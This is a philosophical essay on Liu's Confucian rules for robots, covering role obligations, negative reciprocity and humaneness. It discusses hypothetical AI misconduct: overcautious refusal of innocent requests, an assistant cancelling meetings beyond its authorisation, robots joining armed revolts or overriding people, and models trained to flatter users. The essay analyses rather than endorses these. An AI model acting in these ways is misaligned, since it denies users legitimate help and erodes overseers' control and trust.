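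This supports Liu's view that a robot cannot know how to behave until it knows its role. But Earp and colleagues say that their model describes what people expect and does not show that the expectations are right. Expectations also change. Doctors used to have much more authority over their patients, and a robot built on the norms of a few decades ago would have been paternalistic in a way that many patients now reject. So if a robot's job description is drawn from existing norms, someone still has to decide which of those norms are worth keeping.

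The norms of a single role sometimes conflict. Earp and colleagues ask whether an AI carer should lock the doors to stop an elderly patient from injuring herself. Carers have to look after people but only sometimes have authority to restrain them, so "fulfil your role" supports both locking the doors and leaving them open. They suggest that users who are competent to decide could choose in advance to let the AI override them in certain circumstances, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. This seems better than leaving the decision to the robot or its maker, though it comes too late for a patient who already has severe dementia.

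The company behind a system has its own interests too. Earp and colleagues compare an AI system to a nanny. Parents who hire a nanny care about their child for its own sake, and if they had to let her go, they would try to prepare the child. A company that provides an AI companion need not care about the user in this way, and it can change the companion's behaviour at any time. After one update, the companion chatbot Replika stopped returning its users' sexual advances. A company may also profit from a companion that keeps people dependent on it. Such a companion would fulfil the role its provider gave it, but it would resemble Sung's woman with the job advice, because someone else's interest would shape what it said to the user.

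A Confucian can reply that nobody is free to define a role however they like. In *Analects* 12.11, Confucius tells a duke that in good government the ruler is a ruler, the minister a minister, the father a father and the son a son. Readers commonly take him to mean that these titles carry standards, and that a person can hold a title without meeting them. On this reading, a company could decide to sell a robot carer, but it could not decide that caring means keeping patients quiet. I think this is the most promising way to defend the role rule for old roles such as nurse or teacher, because long practice has given people a fairly good idea of what those jobs require. The defence is weaker for an AI companion, because the role is so new that its standards are mostly set by the companies selling it.

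### Who may assign a role, and what if it is harmful?

Liu's rule does not specify who may assign a robot's role. Suppose a patient's son tells her care robot that its new role is to keep visitors away. If anyone can assign roles, the robot follows the most recent assignment, so the son can use it to isolate his mother. He can also do this if only the owner can assign roles and he bought the robot. The patient needs some say over her own carer, but the rule gives her none. Liu also thinks it conceivable that robots could join an uprising against injustice if designers gave them an appropriate role and set of preferences, but the rule does not specify who would be entitled to assign that role.

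The rule also has no exception for harm. Read literally, it requires a robot whose assigned role is to frighten debtors into paying to do that "first and foremost". Liu could again reply that a role is a moral assignment, so frightening people is not a genuine one. But then someone has to decide which roles are genuine. If the robot decides, it is judging matters outside its job, which the rule was meant to prevent. If people decide before they switch the robot on, the protection comes from their screening, and the rule gives none if the screening fails.

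Respectable roles can also lead to harm. Sung discusses the Ford Pinto, a car that Ford sold in the 1970s with a dangerous fuel tank. Engineers discovered the problem before production began, but by her account loyalty kept many of them from raising it with senior management or going public. They were perhaps fulfilling their role as employees by doing what the company expected, but they were clearly failing in their role as engineers responsible for a safe design. Whether a robot engineer with Liu's rule spoke up would depend on which of these roles its owner had installed, and a company with something to hide would probably install the employee's.

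Earp and colleagues suggest a way to improve the rule. They argue that good subordinates do more than follow instructions. For example, we expect soldiers to refuse orders to harm innocent civilians, so refusing is part of being a good soldier. They do not think AI systems are moral agents who can take responsibility for a refusal, but they think designers ought to build in limits on what users can order. If Liu adopted this, every role would include a duty to refuse seriously harmful orders, so a robot could refuse without leaving its role. But such limits usually bind only users, who can often get around them, and designers can change them.

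### The child at the well

Fang Xudong criticized the role rule in a Chinese journal of medical ethics in 2020. According to Hou (侯), he argued that making loyalty the most important principle could produce robots indifferent to morality. This would conflict with the Confucian admiration for people who act from humaneness or conscience. Fang's example comes from the *Mencius*, in which anyone who suddenly sees a small child about to fall into a well feels alarm and compassion.

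If a delivery robot passes the well with a parcel, its role gives it a duty to deliver the parcel but no duty to the child. The reciprocity rule restricts what the robot does to people, but it does not require a rescue. The humaneness rule concerns moral improvement, which is not what the child needs, and it applies only when someone asks for help. So none of the three rules that Fang was criticising would make the robot stop. The righteousness rule, which Liu added later, might, since saving the child is obviously the most appropriate thing to do. But Liu also insists that no other decision may violate a robot's role, and stopping would delay the delivery.

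Liu's verdict that a passing robot should not divert a runaway trolley does not settle this case, because diverting the trolley kills someone, while pulling a child back from a well harms nobody. Her reason for the verdict is more troubling because it applies equally at the well. She says that under the role rule a passer-by is "under no obligation to take any action". She also cannot appeal to the robot's compassion, because she accepts that robots lack the innate moral feelings Mencius described. She offers principles in place of those feelings, so the principles must cover what compassion would have made a person do.

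The simplest repair is to write a duty of rescue into every role. Mencius would probably approve, since he says elsewhere that a man who normally must not touch his sister-in-law's hand should still pull her out of the water if she is drowning (4A17). The difficulty is deciding how far the duty extends. If every robot must save lives whenever it can, Liu's car may have to sacrifice its driver for the school bus after all. If robots must rescue people from any serious danger, a household robot might start hiding its owner's cigarettes. The duty would have to cover only immediate physical danger and exclude rescues that kill or seriously endanger someone else.

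Even then, many robots would be bad at rescuing people. A robot lawnmower should not try to catch a child, but it could switch off its blades and sound an alarm. Nearly every machine that can recognise an emergency can call for help. A duty to raise the alarm also fits *Analects* 8.14 fairly well, since the robot passes the decision to someone better placed to make it. Raising the alarm is inadequate only when nobody can arrive in time, and in those cases a capable robot should act. This would answer most of Fang's objection, but it would weaken Liu's theory, because a duty that every robot has, whatever its job, does not really come from its role.

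Earp and colleagues' example of a maths tutor shows that the same problem arises even when there is no physical danger at first. If a user is lonely, it may be enough for the tutor to send him elsewhere for support. But if he then says he is about to kill himself, a tutor that returns to algebra behaves terribly, even though it is doing its assigned job.

Fang's other objection, that such a robot would have to be a mere machine, seems to confuse how clever a robot is with which decisions it may make. An interpreter may need great skill to translate a contract but has no authority to decide whether the parties should sign it. Liu expects robots to use judgment within their roles, and her rule would be unnecessary if they could not.

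Fang is closer to the truth about the limits of a role. When a patient stops eating, a care robot has to work out whether he dislikes the food, has become depressed or has decided to die. Disliking the food is a carer's business, but the robot may not take over a decision to die. It needs a good understanding of people to tell these cases apart. A role rule would not make a robot without that understanding safer, because the robot would not notice when it had left its role.

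### Role obligations instead of rights

Tae Wan Kim also gives robots role obligations, but he does so to address how people should treat robots, including whether someone who repeatedly kicks a humanoid robot has wronged it. Many writers who think that robots could have moral status conclude that robots should then have rights. Kim proposes giving them role obligations instead, because he worries that rights set humans and robots against each other and prefers to think of the two as members of a team.

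His model comes from Confucian *li*, or ritual propriety, which he takes to include everyday practices such as shaking hands. Each participant in such a practice has a role and shows respect by performing it properly. On a basketball team, a point guard who never passes to an open teammate plays badly, and any member of the team may complain without claiming a right to the ball. Similarly, an engineer who recklessly endangers a rescue robot during a test fails in his own role on the project. Kicking the robot for fun would be bad for his character, though kicking it to test its balance may be fine.

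In Liu's account, only the robot has obligations, and it owes them to its role. Kim gives the humans obligations too, and he derives everyone's obligations from the purpose of the team, which must include a good life for its members. This is an improvement because it means a manufacturer or customer cannot settle a robot's role alone. A companion robot designed only to maximise profit would not meet Kim's standard, however well it performed its assigned role. Kim also requires robots to be able to object when humans are in charge, which supplies the duty of counsel missing from Liu's rule. He allows a robot to have authority over people, as when software directs warehouse workers, provided it is competent and committed to creating value for everyone involved. The workers must then be able to object to the robot.

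But a robot's team does not include everyone the robot may affect. The children on the school bus are not on the same team as the car and its driver, and the child at the well is not part of the delivery company. Kim sensibly accepts that his model works only in communities organised around roles, such as families, and that elsewhere people should fall back on individual rights. Robots on public streets will constantly meet strangers, so robot ethics cannot rely on role obligations alone.

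### Assistants without a fixed role

Liu's warning against universal robots is hard to reconcile with general-purpose AI assistants, which may draft a contract, explain a rash and plan a holiday for the same person. Earp and colleagues point out that conversational AI can take on many social roles, with or without being instructed to. If "assistant" were treated as such a system's single role, the rule would come close to requiring the machine to obey its user, because an assistant's main duty is to help with what people ask for. That would bring back much of the devotion to a superior that Liu rejected as an account of loyalty.

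Alternatively, each instruction might assign a new role. When a user asks about a rash, the assistant takes on some of a doctor's duties, such as asking about other symptoms and recommending an examination if the rash could be serious. An advantage of this view is that it applies standards that professions have developed over a long time. But it gives the user too much control over the assistant's duties. Someone who wants to make a poison could appoint the assistant as a chemist, and someone who wants flattery could appoint it as an admirer.

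Providers can limit this by setting an outer role that users cannot change, so that a school's tutor remains a tutor even when a pupil tells it to be something else. Similarly, a bank customer may ask a clerk for many things but cannot change the clerk's job. This safeguard depends on the provider keeping control. Earp and colleagues note that people can increasingly run large models on their own computers and customise them without the provider, in which case the user writes both the outer role and the instructions.

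The role rule may be more useful for assistants if it limits what they do to complete a task. An assistant asked to find a free hour in someone's calendar should not cancel a meeting to create one, even if it correctly judges the meeting to be pointless. It can suggest cancelling and wait for an answer. *Analects* 8.14 covers this quite well, and the assistant does not need a profession to follow it. But it needs to know what its user has authorised, and ordinary instructions often leave this unclear. Someone who says "sort out my inbox" may or may not want old messages deleted, and a careful human assistant would ask first.

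## Reciprocity as avoiding what people least want

A robot that keeps to its role can still do its job in ways that hurt people. A care robot could get a frightened patient to take his tablets by holding his jaw open, or it could wait ten minutes and try again. The reciprocity rule restricts such choices by forbidding a robot to inflict on people "the highest displeasure or the lowest preference" when it has other options. Liu wants the rule to stop robots from harming people by choice, causing pain without good reason, or taking away a prized possession unless something more important is at stake.

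### Why the rule is negative

The positive Golden Rule tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated. A man who loves surprise parties might follow it by throwing one for a shy colleague. The negative version in *Analects* 15.24 only tells him not to do to her what he would hate, so he can leave her alone. Liu prefers the negative version because what people do not want varies less than what they want. Almost nobody wants to be humiliated, robbed, harmed or deprived of free will. She also thinks this version avoids imposing one person's tastes on another.

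The claim about common ground is plausible as long as the descriptions are general. Nearly everyone dislikes humiliation, but one patient feels humiliated when a nurse washes him and another when a machine does. The agreement also depends partly on wording. Wanting food and not wanting to go hungry are much the same wish, and people agree on it in either form. The negative rule differs more clearly from the positive one in what it requires, since it forbids taking food from others but does not require people to share their own.

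Following the negative rule can also impose one person's preferences on another. For example, a doctor who would hate to learn that she was dying might keep a fatal diagnosis from a patient who wants to know. This probably happens less often than with the positive rule, because following the negative rule usually means leaving people alone.

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, makes a similar argument about language models. Developers often train these models by asking people which of two answers is better. Cheng argues that "better" depends on who is asking and why, so no number of comparisons can fully capture it, and models learn to agree with the user because agreement looks like quality. What is wrong with an answer is easier to specify. For example, an answer either breaks a rule against self-contradiction or does not, and developers can check each such rule separately.

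Cheng reports no new experiments but cites earlier ones. In one, models that received only penalties for wrong reasoning did as well on mathematics benchmarks as models trained by standard methods. Mathematics suits this approach because people agree about which answers are wrong. Cheng accepts that helpfulness and tone may be hard to train this way, and displeasure seems to pose the same difficulty because it depends so much on the person and the situation.

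Liu's rule also gives up some of the simplicity that Cheng values. A robot has to rank outcomes to find out what people want *least*, whereas each of Cheng's prohibitions needs only a yes or no. Liu's rule permits even a very bad act if every alternative is worse, so Wu Tongli was mistaken in complaining that Liu had turned reciprocity into a list of forbidden acts.

### A preference function for a machine without wants

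*Analects* 15.24 starts from a person's own wishes, and a robot may not have any. Liu raises this problem herself and proposes programming the robot with a scale of human preferences. She takes the idea from Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher who defended functionalism, the view that a state counts as mental because of its role in a system, whatever the system is made of.

In *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam tried to explain what pain is. He thought that mammals and octopuses could both feel pain, and that a single physical state was unlikely to underlie it in every creature that feels it. He suggested that a creature capable of pain probably needs a "preference function", or at least a partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes against each other but may leave other pairs unranked. It also needs an inductive logic, meaning it can learn from experience. Finally, it needs "pain sensors",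 which normally signal damage to its body or dangerous temperatures and pressures, and whose signals rank very low in its preferences.

A care robot's ordering might rank a broken hip as far worse than a missed meal. The robot might learn from experience that a particular patient hates waking early, and its sensors might detect an overheating motor. The sensors do little to help it follow the reciprocity rule, because they detect damage to the robot and not to the patient. Putnam deliberately set aside the question of how we know that other people are in pain, but a care robot has to answer it. It would have to judge from what patients say and do. It also could not learn what a patient least wants by trying things on him, so it would have to ask him or rely on others' reports.

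Putnam's conditions are also in tension with the claim that robots have no desires. If he is right, a robot with all three features meets several of the conditions for feeling pain, and if it were in pain, there would be at least one thing it did not want. Liu could reply that her preference function is only a table of values, and that nothing in the robot cares about them. Putnam's work does not settle whether having such a table would count as preferring. In *The mental life of some machines*, Putnam (1975) declined to discuss how far applying the word "preference" to machines changes or extends its meaning.

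### Is it still reciprocity?

In traditional accounts of *shu*, people use their own likes and dislikes to judge how to treat others. In *A Confucian Adage for Life*, Lippiello quotes Huang Kan, a commentator of the fifth and sixth centuries, who explained *shu* as pondering on oneself in order to measure others. The *Great Learning*, a Confucian classic, compares proper conduct to using a carpenter's square. People should not treat their inferiors in ways they dislike being treated by their superiors, nor serve their superiors in ways they dislike being served by their inferiors. A robot with a preference function judges how to treat people by a standard that somebody else made.

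One possible defence is that the best people do not need to think about themselves either. Tiwald's *ZHU Xi on Self-Focused vs. Other-Focused Empathy* explains how the twelfth-century philosopher Zhu Xi distinguished *shu* from *ren*. Someone practising *shu* notices her own desire to succeed, realises that others share it, and then helps them. Someone with *ren* helps without having to make the comparison. Zhu thought *shu* takes effort, and Tiwald suggests this is because selfish desires get in the way. A robot has no selfish desires to overcome and can consult a patient's preferences without first considering its own, so in this respect it seems closer to *ren* than to *shu*.

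But Tiwald points out that Zhu thinks both virtues require desires similar to the other person's. People who had never wanted food or companionship could feel little empathy for those who lacked them. A robot without desires would therefore have neither virtue in Zhu's sense.

*Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (2023) argues that reciprocity requires a different condition, that both parties recognise each other's position under the same moral law and can reverse roles in thought. It concludes that AI cannot share moral duties with humans on these terms. It accepts that a machine can be a moral agent in a weaker sense, by functioning as a human would in a particular moral context, and Liu requires no more than that. Still, her rule seems to keep the purpose of *shu* but replace its method.

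The change of method has practical drawbacks. A woman whose classmates laughed at her accent can guess how a man with a stammer feels when people finish his sentences, even if nobody has told her. A robot can make the same guess only if its data include similar enough cases. But a robot that does not reason from its own wishes cannot make the doctor's mistake of assuming that everyone would rather not know.

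Some engineers have tried to keep the idea of exchanging places. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) describes a program that learns from rewards and simulates swapping positions with another agent. It evaluates the swapped position using its own past rewards, and a "selfishness" setting determines how much this evaluation affects its behaviour. At one extreme the program considers only its own reward, and at the other only its estimate of the other agent's reward. The paper explicitly models the method on the Golden Rule. The designers built the mechanism for simulating the swap by hand, but hoped a program could eventually learn it.

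A later comparison, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), found the method's empathy rather weak. In simulated environments where a person was trapped in a vat, the program did quite well when the vat was close to the shortest path to its goal, but poorly when a rescue required a detour.

Swapping places also goes wrong if the two agents want different things. The philosopher Herbert Fingarette, whom Lippiello discusses, argued that practising *shu* means imagining being the other person, not just imagining oneself in that person's situation. *EMOTE* (2023) moves toward this by converting the other agent's situation into one that the program can judge by its own values. Its experiments use two agents that collect pellets of different colours. One comparison program swaps the colours, assuming that each agent values its own pellets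 as the other values its own. Another also hides a button that the other agent cannot press. These conversions are easy to write for pellets, but nobody knows how to write one that would let a robot use its dislike of a low battery to understand a person's fear of surgery.

Lippiello reports the sinologist David Nivison's view that *shu* normally governs how people treat those below them, while *zhong* governs how they treat their equals and superiors. *Shu* may also seem an odd virtue for a care robot, then, because the robot nominally ranks below its patients, but it has power over a weak patient when it holds his arm. He most needs the protection of the reciprocity rule in that situation.

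### Three ways to read the rule

As a procedure, the reciprocity rule has four steps:

1. List the actions open to the robot, including doing nothing.
2. Predict what each action could lead to for each person it affects, and how likely each result is.
3. Look up how much each person would dislike each result.
4. Rule out the action that scores worst, as long as another action is available.

The rule does not specify how to calculate the score in the last step. On a *worst-case* reading, the robot scores each action by the worst result it could have, however unlikely. On an *expected-loss* reading, it multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds the results. On an *own-acts* reading, it counts only the losses it inflicts itself, not those from accidents or other people.

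Suppose a confused patient wants to walk out of a nursing home at night. The numbers here are invented. If the robot restrains him, he is certain to suffer a loss of 40 from fear and humiliation. If it lets him leave, he has a 90% chance of coming back unharmed and a 10% chance of being hit by a car, which is a loss of 100. The expected loss from letting him leave is 0.1 × 100, or 10.

The worst-case reading favours restraint, because a loss of 100 is worse than a loss of 40. The expected-loss reading favours letting him go, because an expected loss of 10 is less than 40. The own-acts reading also favours letting him go, because the robot would cause the loss of 40 by holding him, while the car would cause any injury outside.

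The probability of an accident matters only to the expected-loss reading, which favors restraint when the chance exceeds 40%. A worst-case robot would restrain the patient even if the chance were one in a million, so it would hardly ever let anyone go outside. An own-acts robot would let him go even if he were almost certain to die. The own-acts reading also depends on details that seem morally unimportant. If the robot has to unlock the door, for example, someone must decide whether unlocking it counts as inflicting the accident.

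Now suppose the robot can also call a nurse, who will certainly arrive in time and persuade the patient to stay. The patient is annoyed at the delay, which is a loss of 5, but the nurse, not the robot, delays him.

| Action | Worst possible loss | Expected loss | Loss the robot inflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain him | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Let him leave | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Call a nurse | 5 | 5 | 0 |

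Calling the nurse is clearly the best choice, but the rule as written only forbids the worst action. On the worst-case reading, the worst action is letting him leave, so the robot may still restrain him even though a nurse is available. On the expected-loss reading, it is restraint, so the robot may still let him walk into the road. An engineer would have to strengthen the rule so that the robot picks the action with the lowest score. On the own-acts reading, even the stronger rule would not decide between letting him leave and calling the nurse, because both score zero. The robot would have to rely on its role as a carer, which gives it a duty to call for help.

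The effect of the words "when other options are available" also depends on the reading. On the worst-case and expected-loss readings, they excuse a robot that has no better option. A robot that can only hold the patient or let him go may do whichever scores less badly. On the own-acts reading, they excuse almost nothing, because a robot can nearly always do nothing, and doing nothing usually inflicts no loss. The main exceptions are robots already in motion, such as a car that will hit someone whichever way it steers.

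Liu never chooses between these readings, but her verdicts on the trolley cases fit the own-acts reading best. None of her robots pushes the man off the footbridge, although this would reduce the expected number of deaths from five to one. She also says that when action and inaction would both lead to harm, we would want robots to choose inaction. A robot that added up expected losses across everyone involved would be very close to the utilitarian robot she rejects, except that it would count only losses.

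The expected-loss reading also needs more information than a partial ordering provides. An ordering can rank a car accident as worse than restraint without showing how much worse, so there is no number to multiply by 10%. Engineers could get numbers by asking people to compare risks. Someone who was indifferent between certain restraint and a 40% chance of the accident would be rating restraint as 40% as bad as the accident. Few confused patients could answer such a question, so the numbers would have to come from other people or from the patient's earlier life.

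### Whose preferences?

The patient at the door wants to leave now. A year ago, when his mind was clear, he may have asked the staff to stop him if he ever wandered. His daughter may want him kept indoors no matter what. Liu refers to a scale of "human preferences", which leaves open whether the robot should use the patient's wishes, his family's or those of people in general.

Tiwald gives the example of a man called Zhang who is cheerful because he does not know that people are spreading nasty, unfounded rumours about him. An empathetic friend imagines how Zhang would feel if he knew, and so feels sorrow and embarrassment for him. Similarly, a robot could act on what the confused patient would want if he understood the danger. But a robot that could always act on what people would want if they were better informed could override anybody. It would be safer to give most weight to what the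 patient said while he was competent.

Zhang's case also shows that the "highest displeasure" and the "lowest preference" can differ. Rumours he never hears cause him no displeasure, yet he would surely prefer that nobody spread them. A robot that considered only displeasure could spread rumours about its owner as long as he never heard them.

Unusual preferences are a problem for any scale based on what most people want. Most patients would rank death far below a blood transfusion, but some Jehovah's Witnesses would rather die than accept one. A robot that used an average ordering would give such a patient the treatment he least wanted, and would classify this as following the rule. The robot therefore needs to learn individual preferences, at least for serious decisions. This weakens Liu's argument from common ground, because the rule has to work where people disagree.

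Comparing different people's losses is harder still. Suppose a hospital robot must put a noisy machine either beside a patient with a severe migraine, who would suffer a loss of 90, or beside five other patients, who would each suffer a loss of 30. If the robot minimizes the total loss, it puts the machine beside the migraine patient, because 90 is less than 150. If it minimizes the largest loss to any one person, it puts the machine beside the other five. The words "highest displeasure" suggest protecting the person who would suffer most, which would also fit Liu's hope that the rule will stop robots from sacrificing individuals to a greater good. The choice becomes much more serious when a robot must decide whom to rescue first, a question Liu has put to the public in *Survey for Confucian Robotic Ethics project*.

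Adding up the losses assumes that 90 for one patient is three times as bad as 30 for another. Looking for the person hurt most assumes less, but it still requires ranking the migraine patient's loss above the others'. Putnam's preference function describes one organism's preferences and provides no way to compare them with another's. Liu's common ground is useful here because nearly everyone puts death and severe injury close to the bottom, so these could anchor a shared scale. The values for migraines and lost sleep would still be guesses, but a wrong guess about them usually does less damage.

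Some preferences should perhaps not count at all. If a racist patient would most hate sharing a room with a black patient, the rule gives a robot reason to keep the two apart. Fingarette saw a similar difficulty. In Lippiello's account, he took *shu* to involve judging what is right, because otherwise it would permit people to act on wicked desires. The online essay *Confucian golden rule* argues that early Chinese thinkers did not need to deal with such counterexamples, because they never separated the rule from the character of the person applying it. A considerate person would not treat the racist's discomfort as a reason to separate the patients.

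A robot has no such character to rely on. Designers could exclude preferences that depend on contempt for other people, or the righteousness rule could override them. Either approach would handle the racist patient fairly well, but the robot would need a standard of acceptable preferences before it could apply the reciprocity rule, and it cannot derive that standard from what people least want.

### Could a robot join a revolt?

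Liu considers the reciprocity rule more flexible than Asimov's First Law because people may find some things, such as radical injustice, worse than the risk of physical harm. She can therefore imagine robots with a suitable role and preference ordering joining an "insurgence against injustice and abuse".

This conclusion does not follow on every reading of the rule. If the rule covers only the robot's own acts, joining the revolt is wrong, because a robot that fights inflicts injuries, while one that stays at home inflicts nothing and the government commits the injustice. If the rule judges each choice by its worst possible outcome, joining is also wrong unless the revolt is certain to succeed, because a failed revolt leaves people with both the injustice and the injuries.

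Only the expected-loss reading can recommend joining a revolt. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the injustice causes the population a loss of 1,000, the fighting would cause a loss of 300, and the revolt cannot happen without the robots. They should join if they put its chance of success above 30%. Liu became afraid of utilitarian robots because of this kind of calculation. It also conflicts with her hope that the rule will stop robots from sacrificing anyone, because armed revolts almost always involve killing people. Her remark about revolt and her verdict on the footbridge case seem to need different versions of the rule.

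Revolt is also difficult to reconcile with keeping robots to their roles. A care robot could not leave its patients to fight, so Liu has to imagine robots whose assigned role includes fighting. The people who assign that role and fill in the ordering have then effectively decided to revolt. A dictator could also build police robots whose role is to keep order and which rank disorder as worse than injustice, and these robots would follow both rules while crushing a revolt.

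The Confucian tradition offers some support for resistance. According to the historian Yuri Pines, whose work Lippiello summarises, ministers between 770 and 453 BC could defy a ruler, and even act against him, if they believed the interests of the state required it. Mencius defended the overthrow of a tyrant (1B8). But the *Analects* describes a great minister as one who serves his ruler according to the Way and stops serving when he cannot (11.24), so he leaves his post without taking up arms.

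Refusing to do its work would suit a role-bound robot much better than revolt. A surveillance robot could stop reporting dissidents once it learned that the police were torturing them. Refusal fits the own-acts reading because the robot's reports help to cause the torture and refusing injures nobody. The role rule would have to permit the refusal, for instance by treating it as part of the job. The robot would only have to understand what its own reports lead to, not decide whether the government deserved to fall.

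## Humaneness as help with moral improvement

A robot can do its job and avoid hurting people while the person it works for becomes lazier, ruder or more dishonest. The humaneness rule is the only one of Liu's rules that deals with this person's character. It requires the robot to help people improve morally and to refuse to help them do wrong.

### From two passages to two duties

Liu takes *Analects* 6.30, on helping others to succeed, to mean aiding "fellow human beings and other creatures in their quest for self-completion". A machine that followed this rule alone would be dangerous, because it would also help swindlers succeed. Liu therefore uses 12.16, on bringing out the good in people and not the bad, to limit the kind of success a robot may support.

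Passage 6.30 may not be about moral success at all. It opens with the disciple Zigong asking whether someone who gave generously to the people and helped everyone would be humane. Confucius answers that this person would be a sage, and that even the legendary kings Yao and Shun would have found it difficult. The conversation therefore starts from ordinary benefits such as food, and Confucius ranks providing them to everyone above humaneness. Liu could reply with 12.20, which uses the same Chinese word for success and describes the successful person as upright and fond of what is right. Her moral reading is possible, but 6.30 does not exclude helping someone to find a job.

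The rule Liu derives covers only human beings and leaves out the "other creatures". But it is broader than 12.16 in another respect. 12.16 concerns the bad qualities of the person being helped, while Liu adds projects that "produce immorality", which covers wrongs that do not come from bad character. A gullible man who asks his robot to forward a fraudulent investment offer to his friends may have no evil qualities, but the robot should still refuse.

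### Why the robot waits for a request

Liu says the robot should help only after an "explicit request or command", but she puts this condition in her explanation of the rule, not in the rule itself. She includes the condition to stop the robot from deciding for itself what is good for people or what they ought to achieve. An engineer who copied only the rule might build a robot that corrects its owner without being asked.

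Liu has good reason to want the condition, because she expects advanced robots to surpass people intellectually and wants them to be morally better too. If such a machine had a duty to improve its owner and did not need his consent, it might pour away his whisky or block calls from a friend it considered a bad influence, and it could describe either act as assistance.

The *Analects* offers some support for waiting. Liu quotes 7.30, where Confucius says humaneness is at hand as soon as he wants it, and concludes that having the virtue is purely a matter of volition. If she is right, a robot cannot make an unwilling person humane, although it may be able to change his behaviour. She could also have cited 7.8, where Confucius says he teaches only students who are eager to learn.

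The condition does not specify whose request counts. A husband might ask the household robot to cure his wife of her bad temper. The rule excludes this request because it covers only people "in their pursuit of moral improvement", and the wife is not pursuing any. But it also excludes a request that seems reasonable, such as parents asking a robot to teach their son not to hit his sister. A robot nanny could do this as part of its role, but the humaneness rule would give it no reason to.

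### What counts as moral improvement?

The rule that Liu draws from humaneness, the most important Confucian virtue, requires a robot to help people become morally better. It does not require the robot to bring a patient a glass of water or give a tourist directions. The role rule often covers such requests, since bringing water is part of a carer's job. But a delivery robot has no such duty to the tourist, even though giving directions would take only a few seconds.

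Liu describes the humane robot more broadly in her conclusion, where it helps people "to do good deeds, to become better people, and to build a better world", but her rule mentions only becoming better people. A woman who asks a robot to carry soup to a sick neighbour is doing a good deed, whether or not she wants to improve herself. Engineers would do better to use a broader duty to help, on request, with anything decent that does not interfere with the robot's role. This would cover the soup and the tourist, and be closer to 6.30.

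Even when someone wants to improve, it is not obvious how a robot should help. Suppose a man asks his household robot to help him become a more considerate husband. The robot could remember his wife's birthday, choose the flowers and write the card. He would then seem more considerate, but he would get less practice at being considerate than before. The robot would probably help him more by reminding him a week before the birthday and letting him write the card himself.

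Huang Ge's *人工智能道德增强* (2022), a Chinese paper on AI moral enhancement, distinguishes between machines that make ethical decisions directly, artificial moral advisers, and systems that help people through a relationship with them. Huang is most hopeful about the last kind. Machines that make the decisions seem to fit Liu's rule worst, because the husband does not learn to decide well if the robot decides for him. In *机器人养老是解决老龄化问题的出路吗*, Wang Jue (2024) sees a similar choice in elder care between robots that take over roles people ought to fill and robots that only support people in those roles. A robot that visits a mother in her son's place may be useful to him, but it does not help him become a better son.

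If the husband asks the robot to tell him whenever he is being selfish, its honest answers may also upset him a great deal, and Liu lets the reciprocity rule override the duty to assist. But his request is good evidence that he would rather hear the criticism. If he changes his mind during an argument and tells the robot to be quiet, it should stop, because continuing would put his old request above his present one, and he can easily ask again the next day.

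### Can a robot recognise immorality?

A robot can fulfil the duty to refuse only if it can recognise wrongdoing. Yet the role rule leaves judgments outside the robot's job to other people, and it is hard to see how a robot could follow that rule and also refuse whatever is immoral.

Liu could answer that declining to take part in something is different from taking over somebody's decision. A pharmacist who refuses a forged prescription is not deciding how the customer should live, and a robot that refuses to help forge a signature is controlling only its own conduct. The humaneness rule does not require it to stop the forger, warn the victim or call the police. This makes the two rules easier to combine, but the robot still has to judge that the forgery is wrong, even if a narrow role limits what it does about that judgment.

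The robot will sometimes judge wrongly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it receives 10,000 requests, 10 of which involve wrongdoing. It recognises 95% of the wrongful requests but mistakes 2% of the innocent ones for wrongful. It would then refuse nine or ten wrongful requests and about 200 innocent ones, so fewer than one refusal in twenty would be justified. Liu's rule does not specify how certain the robot must be before it refuses. A sensible engineer would often have the robot ask a question first, such as whether the user's father knows that she is using his credit card. This would barely inconvenience an honest user, though a dishonest one could lie.

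A robot often can't tell from the wording of a request whether the user's purpose is honest. A man who asks for his father's bank details may have legal authority over the account, or he may be stealing from his father. Users can also split a dishonest project into steps that look harmless on their own, such as having the robot copy a company's letterhead one day and print a letter the next.

Even a robot that knew all the facts would need a standard of right and wrong. In *Analects* 13.18, a governor boasts of a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that among his people, fathers cover up for their sons and sons for their fathers, and that this is where uprightness lies. If a son asks a robot to keep quiet about his father's theft, an engineer might see the request as helping a thief, while a Confucian might think the son was doing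 right. Liu leaves filial piety out of her robot's virtues, but the problem remains because the son may still have that virtue and the robot has to judge his project.

### A mother who wants to deceive her daughter

Suppose an elderly woman lives at home with a care robot, and her daughter phones the robot every evening to ask how her mother is. The mother might ask the robot to help her deceive her daughter in several ways.

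| Her request | Duty to assist | Duty to refuse | Role rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a surprise party for her daughter secret | Does not apply | Does not apply | Permits it |
| Say that she has not fallen, when she has | Does not apply | Unclear | Requires the robot to get her medical help, but does not settle whether it may lie |
| Say that the bank made a mistake, when she has taken money from her daughter's account | Does not apply | Applies | Gives little guidance, because the money has nothing to do with her care |

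The party and the theft are easy cases. The lie about the fall is harder because the mother fears her daughter will move her into a nursing home. The lie protects the mother's control over her own life, but it also keeps her daughter from arranging a handrail.

A carer should check whether the mother is injured and tell a nurse or doctor if necessary. Carers should keep a competent patient's medical information private, so the robot has no general duty to tell the daughter. It could say that her mother prefers to discuss her health herself. This avoids the lie, but it protects the mother's privacy only if the robot gives the same answer every evening. If it said this only after a fall, the daughter would soon work out what it meant.

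The duty to assist would apply if the mother said she was ashamed of lying to her daughter and asked for help telling her the truth. The robot could then let her rehearse the conversation. Liu's request condition seems to prevent the robot from offering this help unasked, although a good friend probably would.

### Robots as friends who make us better

Zhu and colleagues think Confucius would probably say that a social robot is not worth having as a companion if it cannot help people improve morally. They model the relationship on friendship. In *Analects* 1.8 Confucius advises against befriending people who are not one's equals, and the philosophers David Hall and Roger Ames interpret Confucian friendship as hierarchical, with one friend morally ahead of the other. Zhu and colleagues conclude that people should look for robots that can make them better people, and compare robots by their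 effects on character as well as by the tasks they can do.

The passage fits the proposal awkwardly. If both friends followed Confucius's advice, the better one would have to refuse the other's friendship. This problem may not arise with robots, since they do not choose their owners, but the owner still needs a robot that is at least his moral equal. Being more reliable than most people, for example by never forgetting an appointment, is not enough to make a robot a moral guide.

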